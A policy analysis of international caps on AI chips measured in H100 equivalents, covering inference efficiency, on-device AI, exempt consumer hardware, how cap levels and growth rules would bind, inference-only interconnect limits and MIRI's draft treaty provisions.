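| The cap counts | GB300s allowed for every 100 H200s retired | Inference after replacing a fifth of the stock | Inference after replacing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
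| Chips | 100 | 2.4 times | 8 times |
| H100e | 40 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Inference Performance Index | 12.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The table relies on modeled performance. When Epoch AI checked the modeled figures against a real run of Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index implied. The ratios still hold if the H200 falls short by the same proportion, but it may not, because software for older chips is often better tuned for older models and worse tuned for new ones.

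The 1.8-fold gain is also unlikely to repeat every year. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, but the 8-bit computing sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Agentic capacity per H100e of new chips therefore rose only about 1.3-fold. The next generation, Rubin, could even lower capacity per H100e. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about 3.3 times the GB300's figure, while the index rises only 2.2-fold. If 8-bit speed rises in step with 4-bit speed, an H100e of Rubin will do about a third less agentic inference than an H100e of GB300.

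Chip designers would make different choices under a cap, however, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 around American limits on arithmetic performance. Nearly seven H20s count as one H100e, and together they have more than seven times the memory bandwidth of an H100. They are an expensive way to buy computing power, and they process new prompts slowly. But if a country is willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity, a cap measured in H100e could be very loose for agents whose prompts are mostly cached.

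Negotiators could count inference capacity directly, but buyers would then favor chips with a lot of arithmetic capacity and little memory instead, which are better suited to large training runs than to serving users. If the treaty is meant to slow the development of dangerous models while sparing commercial use, H100e is the better unit, and its looser limit on inference is an advantage.

### Where the gains go

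People may use up efficiency gains by asking for harder work. Epoch AI notes that model answers to benchmark questions have been getting longer, and agents carry far longer histories than chatbots do. Based on Epoch AI's capacity figures, if serving software became three times as efficient while the typical request grew from 8,000 to 25,000 input tokens, the two changes would roughly cancel out. Caching reduces this effect considerably, and SemiAnalysis' own programmers are surely heavier users than most, but efficiency per token is still a poor measure of efficiency per finished task.

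Rebound is the extra use that follows when efficiency makes each use cheaper. Suppose an improvement halves the computing that each token needs and there is no cap on chips. If the price elasticity of demand for tokens is 1, users buy twice as many tokens and the industry needs as many chips as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry needs 29% fewer chips, and with an elasticity of 2 it needs twice as many.

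Under a binding cap, the number of chips can't respond, so rebound affects prices instead. As long as the cap still binds, the fixed stock produces twice as many tokens in all three cases. With an elasticity of 1, the price of a token halves and the price of an hour of computing doesn't change. With 0.5, the price of computing halves, so the shortage eases. With 2, the price of computing rises 41%, because cheaper tokens attract so many new uses that companies compete harder for the chips. Efficiency always helps users, but it reduces the scarcity price only if their demand is inelastic, as it seems to be in the short run.

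Many of the same improvements also make training faster and cheaper, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, which requires inference, and the training process strengthens whatever worked. In the MLPerf round that Hardwareluxx covered, Google ran a reinforcement learning test on 640 of its chips, generating code and training on the results at the same time. The training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting.

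More efficient inference also frees chips for research. Suppose a country is at its cap of one million H100e and uses half for serving users and half for research. If each answer then needs half as much computing and the number of answers stays the same, serving users takes 250,000 H100e. Research can then use 750,000, up from 500,000, without changing the total stock. A government that wanted the efficiency gains to go to users would need some control over how companies divide their chips, which a stock cap alone does not provide.

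## Could AI use move to phones and personal computers outside the cap?

Most proposals for a cap count data-center accelerators but not phones or laptops. Running a model on the user's own phone or computer, called on-device inference, therefore doesn't require a capped chip.

### What a device needs

The model has to fit in the device's memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 4 GB. To write a token, the device must read all 4 GB, and it usually has only one user to write for. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, give the limit this puts on speed:

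tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

A device that reads 100 GB a second can therefore write at most 25 tokens a second. That is several times faster than most people read, but if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits more than three minutes for the answer to start.

The table applies the formula to the same model on four machines. The specifications for the RTX 5090, a gaming card, come from Nvidia, and the rest come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025).

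| Device | Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Most tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 | 15 |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 | 137 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 448 |
| Nvidia H200 (data center) | 141 GB | 4,800 | 1,200 |

Memory must also hold the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, a typical model of this size, stores about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. At 88,000 tokens, the median input in SemiAnalysis' replay of coding sessions, the cache would take up 11.5 GB, which is almost three times as much as the model and too much for the phone to hold. A device with enough memory and 100 GB a second of bandwidth would slow to about 6 tokens a second, because it has to read both the model and the cache for every token it generates.

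OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B needs roughly 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter but reads only about 5 billion parameters per token, so it suits a computer with a lot of fairly slow memory, like the Mac.

On a phone, the battery also limits use. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The phone drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question, or about 350 joules. A 14-watt-hour battery would last for about 140 such questions, or an hour and a half of continuous text generation.

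### How far behind are the models that fit?

In 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in July 2025 scored 53 on a composite index of benchmarks, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But GPT-5, released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69.

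Those data end in August 2025. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But that comparison includes models of any size. Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, would need 16 RTX 5090s just to store its parameters, so the lag for a single card must be longer. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 6 to 12 months for personal-assistant tasks, using models that run on consumer hardware. "Within about a year" still looks right, but the evidence for 2026 is less direct than it was for 2025.

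The lag also varies by task. In cyber capabilities, open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, warns that an average across benchmarks can hide a large gap on one test. Small models are also more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the scores suggest.

Claims about phones need even more caution. The investor Tunguz writes that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on a phone, but his comparison uses only one coding test.

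### What share of questions can a local model answer?

The Stanford study *Intelligence per Watt* is the largest attempt to answer this question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, defined as models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million questions. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and the others came from two sets of exam questions. A local model succeeded on a chat prompt if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. On the other questions, its answer had to be correct.

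In the headline result, local models can answer 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, which overstates their ability. On a test with ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time. The models weren't guessing, but a user can't know in advance which one will be right.

The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 71%, and it needs something like the 128 GB Mac. The best local model answered 23% in 2023 and 49% in 2024. Results were much better for chat (89%) than for reasoning (65%). Even the whole group could answer only about 41% of reasoning questions in architecture and engineering.

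Those tests all used single questions, whereas *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon et al.) tested agents that research, write code and manage schedules. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with the small Qwen3.5-9B inside existing software cut accuracy by 25 to 39 percentage points, and rewriting the prompts recovered only 5 points. When a large cloud model redesigned the whole local setup, including its tools and memory, the tuned versions came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average and matched or beat it on four of eight benchmarks. The cloud model was needed only for the tuning, so a capped country could spare the chips for it. But the result covers tasks the team had tuned for, and an ordinary user's requests are less predictable.

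Longer jobs are harder to move to personal computers. On 80 tasks in a computer terminal, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on a Mac and 39.7% on eight H100s, but the Mac took about 11 times as long. Li and colleagues point out that when a local agent fails often, failed runs account for most of the cost of each solved task. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four runs on average to solve a task, and someone has to identify the three that failed.

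### How much demand could leave the data center?

As with routing, the share of requests that could move is much larger than the share of computing that could move, because the easiest requests are short. No company publishes a breakdown of its computing by type of use, so the first column below is an assumption and the second is a judgment based on the tests above.

| Type of use | Assumed share of inference computing | Portion that could move | Computing freed |
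|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat, writing, transcription | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Harder single questions | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Images and video | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Long agentic work | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Recommendations, advertising, search | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 23% |

Transcription is the easiest use to move, since good speech models are small enough for a phone. Recommendations can't move because the model has to choose among everyone's posts and advertisements. There is little evidence on images, but *INAR-VL* (2026) tested a router for questions that combine pictures and text. The router kept 36% of requests on the local device and recovered 71% of the accuracy that would be lost by running every request there.

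Between 10% and 30% of demand could plausibly move to phones and personal computers. If 23% moved, the same data centers could serve 1.3 times as much demand. If the need for computing grows 2.5-fold a year, that would cover about three and a half months of growth, compared with six weeks at 10% and almost five months at 30%. The share that can move will rise as small models improve and fall as agents account for more of the demand, and the second effect may well be stronger.

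Local models would also lower the cost of a cap by making demand more elastic. If users can switch to them when the price of computing rises, the economy loses less from the same cut in inference.

### Why a billion phones are not a data center

In theory, the world's phones have a lot of computing power. The iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor can do 35 trillion operations a second, so about 57 of these phones equal one H100. A billion of them would equal 17.5 million H100e, nearly as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

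Very little of that is usable. Most phones are weaker than this one, and an owner who uses AI for ten minutes a day leaves the processor idle more than 99% of the time. At that rate, the billion phones would do about as much work as 120,000 H100s running constantly. The phones also can't practically pool their memory to run a larger model, because home and mobile connections are far too slow.

Even a busy personal chip loses the benefit of batching, which means processing many users' requests together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured this benefit on Nvidia's B200. Going from one user to 64 raised the B200's power from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per answer from an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6,449 joules to 548. These figures imply that the B200 produced about 41 times as many answers in the same time for 3.5 times the power.

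The cost of hardware shows the same problem. An RTX 5090 bought for $2,500 and used for AI half an hour a day over four years costs about $3.40 per hour of use and serves one person. Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for one H100e, which can serve dozens of people at once. But someone who already owns the card for games pays only for the extra electricity.

Memory also limits how quickly devices could take over more work. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. Adding 8 GB to a billion of them would take 8 billion GB, as much memory as 42 million B200s contain. People keep their phones for several years, so better phones would take years to reach most users. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that sustained increases in memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models. A cap might ease this somewhat, because the companies that make memory for accelerators also make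 it for phones and computers and could shift some production to those devices.

### Exempt chips and the clusters they invite

Exempting phones and personal computers protects a useful part of commercial AI, but inspectors don't count the computing capacity on those devices. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A cap that slowed frontier development would also delay this spread, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

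The larger problem for a cap is that companies could build clusters from exempt parts. By its specifications, an RTX 5090 counts as about 0.42 H100e, more than an A100, a data-center chip. At $2,500 a card, a thousand H100e would take about 2,400 cards and cost about $6 million before servers. That is about $6,000 per H100e, a small fraction of what Chinese companies paid for the H20. The cards lack the fast direct links of data-center chips, so they are poorly suited to training large models, but they can still run a small model on each card or many small experiments.

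Desktop computers are also becoming harder to distinguish from data-center hardware. Dell sells a desktop workstation with a GB300, the chip used in Nvidia's current racks. If a treaty exempted all desktop computers, a company could acquire data-center chips outside the cap by buying workstations.

Negotiators could draw the line in several ways:

| A chip counts if it has | Counted | Exempt | Ordinary buyers affected |
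|---|---|---|---|
| More than 48 GB of memory | H200, 128 GB Mac | RTX 5090, 40 GB A100 | People who run larger models at home |
| Bandwidth above 1,000 GB per second | H200, A100, RTX 5090 | Phones, the Mac | Buyers of the fastest gaming cards |
| Data-center links to other chips | H200, A100 | RTX 5090, phones, the Mac | Almost nobody |
| A place in a cluster above a set size | Any chip in a large cluster | Any chip on its own | Some small firms and universities |

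A memory limit is the worst of these for a treaty meant to spare users. The Mac that runs the best local models would count toward the cap, while an older data-center chip would be exempt. A bandwidth limit better separates today's consumer chips from data-center chips, but gaming cards get faster with each generation, so negotiators would have to keep raising it.

Counting gaming cards toward the cap would be very expensive for the people who buy them. If a binding cap added $2 an hour to the price of an H100e, the right to hold an RTX 5090 would be worth about $7,400 a year, roughly three times what the card cost, even if its owner only played games for two hours each evening.

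Exempting the cards doesn't fully protect these buyers either, because AI companies would want the cards too. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, a card running constantly would do about $16,500 worth of computing a year. Even if its missing links and small memory cut that to a quarter, a company could recover $2,500 in about seven months, before paying for power and servers. Gamers would have to outbid these companies, as they had to outbid cryptocurrency miners in 2021, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to make more of whatever the treaty exempted.

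A limit on cluster size stops companies from using exempt cards in bulk. It would probably be best to count every chip with data-center links, and to count other chips only in clusters above a threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100e, which would let an owner keep 38 RTX 5090s together. Those cards would draw about 22 kilowatts and be easy to hide in a workshop, while 2,400 cards would draw 1.4 megawatts and be harder to hide.

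A company could still spread its cards over a hundred small sites and serve users from all of them. If the treaty aims to slow large training runs while leaving commercial use alone, that loophole is tolerable. But the same sites could also run thousands of small experiments, which help developers train better models with less computing.

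## How high must a cap be to leave commercial use alone?

Phones and personal computers could take over perhaps 10% to 30% of inference demand. Data centers would have to serve the rest, so a cap that doesn't restrict commercial use needs room for growth.

How long the headroom lasts depends on two growth rates. Let g be the factor by which demand for inference grows each year, and e the factor by which the output of each counted unit (one H100e, say) grows. The number of units that users need then grows by a factor of g/e a year. If demand grows fivefold and each H100e delivers three times as much, users need 1.67 times as many H100e as the year before. A cap at K times today's need starts to bind after T years, where:

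(g/e)^T = K, so T = ln K ÷ ln(g/e)

If e is at least as large as g, the need never grows and a cap above today's level never binds.

| Demand grows (g) | Output per unit grows (e) | Units needed grow | Cap at 3 times today's need binds after | Cap at 10 times binds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
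| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |

These figures are illustrative because nobody knows g or e well. Even so, raising the cap from 3 to 10 times today's need adds only one to two and a half years. A cap meant to last ten years would have to be about 165 times today's need in the bottom row and about 1,000 times in the middle row.

The tenfold figure for g comes from token counts, which mix large and small models. For e, better software might give an ordinary operator 1.5 to 2 times as much output in a year, and newer hardware might give 1.3 to 1.8 times as much per H100e. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 2 to 3.6 before anyone switches to a smaller model, so an e of 5 assumes that some users switch. An error in either rate shifts the binding date most when g and e are close. With g at 10 and a cap at 10 times today's need, raising e from 3 to 5 delays the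 binding date by 1.4 years, while raising it from 7 to 9 delays it by 15 years.

Negotiators could estimate the ratio g/e without knowing either rate by counting the chips that serve users. If Deloitte is right that inference rose from a third of AI computing in 2023 to half in 2025, its share grew about 22% a year. The whole stock tripled in 2025, so computing for users grew by a factor of roughly 3.7, a little faster than in the top row.

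That pace can't last, because the stock is now growing only about 2.6-fold a year. A cap at ten times today's total stock can't bind until the stock reaches that level, which would take 2.4 years at that rate. Any shortage before then would be due to limited chip production rather than the treaty.

But builders would feel the cap earlier than users. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. A company that starts one today would finish only a few months before a ten-times cap started to bind, and a company that starts next year would finish after that. Any planned increase in the cap would therefore have to be announced at least two years ahead.

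### Borrowing chips from research

A country that reaches its cap could switch chips from research to serving users. If half the stock does research and all of it switches, capacity for users doubles. This delays the binding date by ln 2 ÷ ln(g/e), which is about seven months in the top row of the table, one year in the middle row and sixteen months in the bottom row. The delay is the same for any K, and a country can make this switch only once.

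Moving all the research chips to commercial use could also backfire, since some of the efficiency gains come from research on smaller models. Suppose g is 5, and stopping research cuts e from 3 to 2. A cap at ten times today's need would then bind after 3.3 years, even with the extra chips, compared with 4.5 years if researchers had kept them. A single small country could avoid this by using models developed elsewhere, but a worldwide cap would leave no uncapped country to develop them.

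### What forecasts say about the stock in 2030

The *Compute Forecast* published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 projected 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. Its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year implied about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to the later count of about 20 million.

Extending the recent growth in chip sales gives about 2.2 billion H100e at the end of 2030. This is hard to believe because spending would have to keep rising 68% a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of current US output.

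Several forecasters expect a slowdown for more physical reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. That alone would push a trillion-dollar cluster back from around 2030 to around 2035. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips will slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It still predicts 370 gigawatts of AI computing in 2031, up from about 30.

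At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 chips, 370 gigawatts would run more than 330 million H100e, and newer chips do more work per watt. A worldwide cap of 200 million H100e, ten times the 2025 stock, would therefore bind before 2031 even on this slower path. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cap would bind in spring 2028.

Forecasts of power use don't all count the same equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives just over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws twice that, so the 0.7-kilowatt figure probably covers only the chips.

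The forecasts also differ by more than definitions can explain. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that all the world's data centers will use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 114 gigawatts. Europe 2031's 370 gigawatts for AI alone would use about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year even if the equipment ran at 60% of capacity. A government that based its cap on the agency's figure could accidentally set a very tight one.

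### The same chips can train a very large model

Suppose a country breaks the treaty's spirit and puts its chips to work on training for 90 days, at 35% of their peak speed:

operations = H100e × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400)

Each H100e contributes 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, so the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 10²⁹. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole stock could do roughly 200 training runs of that size, and 1% of it could do two.

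The 10²⁹ figure is an upper bound, because the chips are spread across many sites and no one has trained a model across all of them. But the largest known site, Colossus 2, holds 1.5 million H100e and could alone supply 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Grok 4 is also becoming outdated as a comparison, because training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continues, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 11 times as much compute as Grok 4's, which would still require only about a million H100e.

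To prevent a country from completing a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, a cap could be no higher than about 92,000 H100e. It would have to be lower still if the country were willing to train for six months. By comparison, OpenAI alone used around 900,000 H100e to serve its users in 2025.

A fleet of chips that can handle everyone's ordinary chat can also train a frontier model with its spare capacity, which helps explain why the gap is so wide. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical exchange with a half-trillion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and that ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, a year of chat takes about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4's training took. That total excludes long agentic tasks, which take far more computing.

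A cap high enough to leave commercial use alone can't by itself prevent large training runs. Better chips don't solve this, because a new chip that serves more users per H100e can still use its arithmetic for training.

### What a high ceiling could still do

A high cap limits how bad the worst breach could be. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Software progress pauses while the stock of chips keeps growing under a cap. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organization Forethought, objects that if the deal collapses, the extra chips will make the resulting race much faster. Forethought is mainly worried about AI systems improving AI software in a loop, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes the loop run about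 five times faster. The plan's hundredfold growth in computing by 2033 would then make it run about 25 times faster.

By the same estimate, a worldwide cap of 200 million H100e would make such a race in 2030 about five times slower than a stock of 2.2 billion would. That is a real benefit if the estimate is roughly right, but nobody has observed such a loop. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer doubts that speed is the main source of danger. The reviewer thinks researchers' knowledge of how to control AI when the race begins matters more, and a longer delay gives them time to learn.

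Forethought would start with no growth in hardware, because governments can allow more chips later, while destroying valuable ones would meet fierce resistance. The same logic favors setting a cap low and raising it later. But users would have to wait about two years for each new round of data centers, and at the growth rates in the table, a lot of demand can build up in that time.

How much a country could add to its chip stock by breaking the treaty also depends on the factories it controls. If the world froze its stock at the 53 million H100e projected for the end of 2026, and chips lasted five years, owners would need about 11 million H100e of replacements a year. That is a third of what the industry was on course to sell in 2026. The other two-thirds of the production lines would stand idle, and a country that controlled them could restart them after leaving the treaty. The commentary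 on *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the model treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same concern and recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

A high cap would eventually slow the growth of training, too. If the largest developer could use a tenth of a 200-million stock, its biggest 90-day run would be about 10²⁹ operations. On the fivefold trend, training runs would reach that size around the end of 2028. After that, they could grow only by lasting longer or using a bigger share of the chips. Research into better methods would suffer less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged past innovations and examined how many a developer could have made under various limits on hardware or total operations. It concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow this progress dramatically,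 although some of the levels it tested might slow it.

Finally, a high cap would make counting chips routine, which any later limit on training would need, though that limit would also need a much more accurate count. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that inspectors have to verify all computing above the amount that makes a violation possible. If the violation is training another Grok 4, missing 92,000 H100e out of 20 million is enough, so an error of about half a percent would make a training limit unenforceable, even though it would hardly matter for a commercial ceiling.

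### Ceilings that move

A fixed cap goes out of date within a few years, so negotiators might prefer one that adjusts, but every adjustment rule gives someone a reason to cheat.

An indexed ceiling would be multiplied each year by the measured value of g/e. Companies that want more chips would inflate measured demand, for instance by adding automatic summaries from a small model to every page. They would also hide efficiency gains. If output per chip triples but companies report a factor of 2.5, and demand grows fivefold, the ceiling doubles when it should have risen by two-thirds. That leaves 20% more chips than users need, which the companies can use for research. National regulators would have little reason to object, because their own country gets the chips. Inspectors could run standard tests on a sample of machines, but the tests wouldn't measure the efficiency of a laboratory's private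 models.

Chip designers could game a cap measured in H100e by putting more memory on each H100e. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this in its rule for small clusters, which counts a cluster if it exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined 1,280 GB of memory. Ten H200s therefore count, although they have the computing capacity of only ten H100s. A national cap could use the same two tests, but it would then restrict users more, because memory is so useful for inference.

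Indexing can also work company by company. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways carbon markets give out free allowances, and propose something similar for AI companies' computing operations. Suppose two companies serve the same number of users, one with 100,000 H100e and the other with 60,000. If allowances equal 90% of past use, the wasteful company gets 90,000 and the efficient one 54,000. A benchmark gives both the same amount for the same output. If the benchmark is 10% below the two companies' average use, each gets 72,000, and the efficient company has 12,000 to sell. The benchmark is fairer, but allowances grow with output, so companies could earn more chips by making their answers longer, and the total has no ceiling unless the treaty adds one.

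A growth-rate limit is simpler. According to the LessWrong review, Plan A caps the growth of total robot and computing production at fourfold a year. The review also quotes a US ceiling of 5 billion H100e in 2032. The United States had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would reach 5 billion by the end of 2032 if its stock grew around 2.3-fold a year, slightly below the recent pace. The ceiling binds in the scenario only because AI has made far more investment worthwhile by then.

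A tighter growth limit would cause shortages gradually. If the need for chips grew 2.5-fold a year and the treaty allowed only a doubling, the stock would cover 80% of the need after one year and about half after three. Countries could game a growth limit by buying heavily before the starting date, since a country that added 20% to its base would be allowed 20% more chips every year afterwards. But a generous base would also give countries a reason to declare smuggled chips, which they would hide if the ceiling were fixed.

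Tradable permits keep the total number of chips fixed and let companies decide who gets them. In Plan A, governments auction the permits and owners can trade them freely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on computing and robots that pays for a universal income. It adds that permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because owners have to buy them before they build. Trading would keep the economic loss low by moving chips from trivial uses to valuable ones. Auctions would also give the public much of the scarcity income that chip owners would otherwise collect.

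But an auction gives permits to the highest bidder regardless of how the chips will be used, and a laboratory planning a large training run can outbid a hospital. A rich company could also buy permits and leave them unused to keep them from its rivals, so the rules would need to limit how many one company can hold. Trading between countries is also risky because a government could buy up permits for several years, then withdraw from the treaty and keep the chips.

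A treaty could instead sell extra capacity at a set price, which would limit how much scarcity could cost users. The price would have to be substantial. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed electricity tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add less than 8 cents an hour to the cost of an H100. A fee of $2 per H100e-hour would add 44% to the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay, enough to drive away many users. Yet it would add only about $400 million to the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a fee that hurts small businesses might not stop any frontier runs.

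Governments could cheat even more easily than companies. If the fee goes to the national treasury, a government can return the money to its AI companies as a subsidy, so the extra chips cost the country nothing. To prevent this, the fee would have to go outside the country, for example into an international fund.

### A separate allowance for chips that only serve users

The most direct way to ease the conflict is to allow many more chips if they can't take part in large training runs. *AI 2040* suggests something like this for personal computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, governments could cap ordinary consumer chips but not chips redesigned to prevent training. For data centers, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants companies to start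 building kits that convert existing chips to inference only (interview reported in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

The most promising conversion is to slow the cables between groups of chips, so that they can carry text but not the huge updates that chips exchange in training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast links between racks, which carry about 400 GB a second, with copper ones that carry perhaps 100 MB, or using devices that verify an even lower limit of 100 KB. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 2,000 GB:

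| Link between racks | Time to send one full update |
|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | 5 seconds |
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours |
| 100 KB per second | 231 days |

Training needs thousands of such updates, so either link would make the usual method impractically slow. The 100 KB limit would also hurt users. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of GB200s can write 400,000 tokens a second for short requests while reading eight times as many. At about four bytes per token, that is 14 MB of text a second in total, which fits easily through the 100 MB link but is more than 100 times what the 100 KB link can carry. The higher limit therefore looks better for commerce, but it also gives a cheater more bandwidth for training, and developers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates.

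MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Another team has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single server tray. Inspectors would look only at data about the traffic, not at users' messages. This is encouraging, but a laboratory prototype is far from a system that can resist a government with physical access to its own data centers. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

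Operators could remove the limiters, run hidden cables between groups, or train inside each group. The 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest could perform about 7 × 10²³ operations in 90 days with H100s, just under the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues. With GB200s, the same number of chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ and exceed the limit. The groups would therefore have to shrink as chips improve, while the models they serve might need more memory. Thousands of groups could also each run a different small experiment.

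The hardest loophole to close requires no tampering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. These attempts are inference, and they produce text, which can be sent over a slow connection. A company could generate them on a very large stock of inference-only chips and send them to a much smaller training cluster under the ordinary cap. The same chips could also run coding agents that do research for the company. To stop either practice, inspectors would have to know who was requesting the outputs and why.

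## Do limits on use leave the AI economy unharmed?

In principle, a limit on use lets a company serve as many customers as it likes. Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), most existing AI services would probably continue. But it would stop developers from building more capable general models, and some of its articles could also restrict ordinary service.

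### What companies could still train

Under the draft, anyone may do a training run of up to 10²² operations without permission. Larger runs need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. The ceiling on further training is lower, at 10²³, for models that existed before the agreement. People have already downloaded many of these models, so governments can't take them back but can try to prevent large modifications.

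Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The first two rows below are based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token.

| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting Kimi K2.6 to 1 billion tokens of company documents | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| Updating Kimi K2.6 with 300 billion tokens | 5.8 × 10²² | Needs approval |
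| A new 8-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3, as originally trained | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden |

A company could adapt Kimi to about 50 billion tokens of its own text without needing permission, and developers could keep old models up to date. But nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without an exemption, which the draft offers for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

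MIRI's *Summary* compares the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100 equivalents (H100e), to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A small firm could still run Kimi on eight H200s in its own office. They count as 8 H100e and hold 1,128 GB of memory, which is under the 1,280 GB limit. A GB200 rack would need monitoring because it has about 11 times the permitted capacity.

### More chips, but perhaps not better ones

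Scher and colleagues rejected a ban on new AI chips because of "the cost of losing the value that these chips could have produced" outside AI research, and because they think inspectors can track new chips from the factory. But two of their provisions could still restrict the supply of computing. One allows the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit yearly chip production to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications." If the council took "modest" to mean 10% a year, the limit would in practice cap the world's stock at about 58 million H100e at the end of 2027, up from about 53 million a year earlier. On recent trends, the stock would reach about 137 million by then.

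The other provision restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. If the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar stopped, the same spending after three years would buy only 30% as much computing as if the improvement had continued. Companies could presumably still build chips they had already designed, so the loss would be delayed. The agreement's technical body could instead permit such research under monitoring.

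### Bills for the owners

Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building within 120 days and use them remotely. Suppose a hospital with 100 H100s loses two weeks of use during the move. Renting replacements at $4.50 an hour each would cost about $150,000, a bearable 5% of what the chips cost at 2025 prices.

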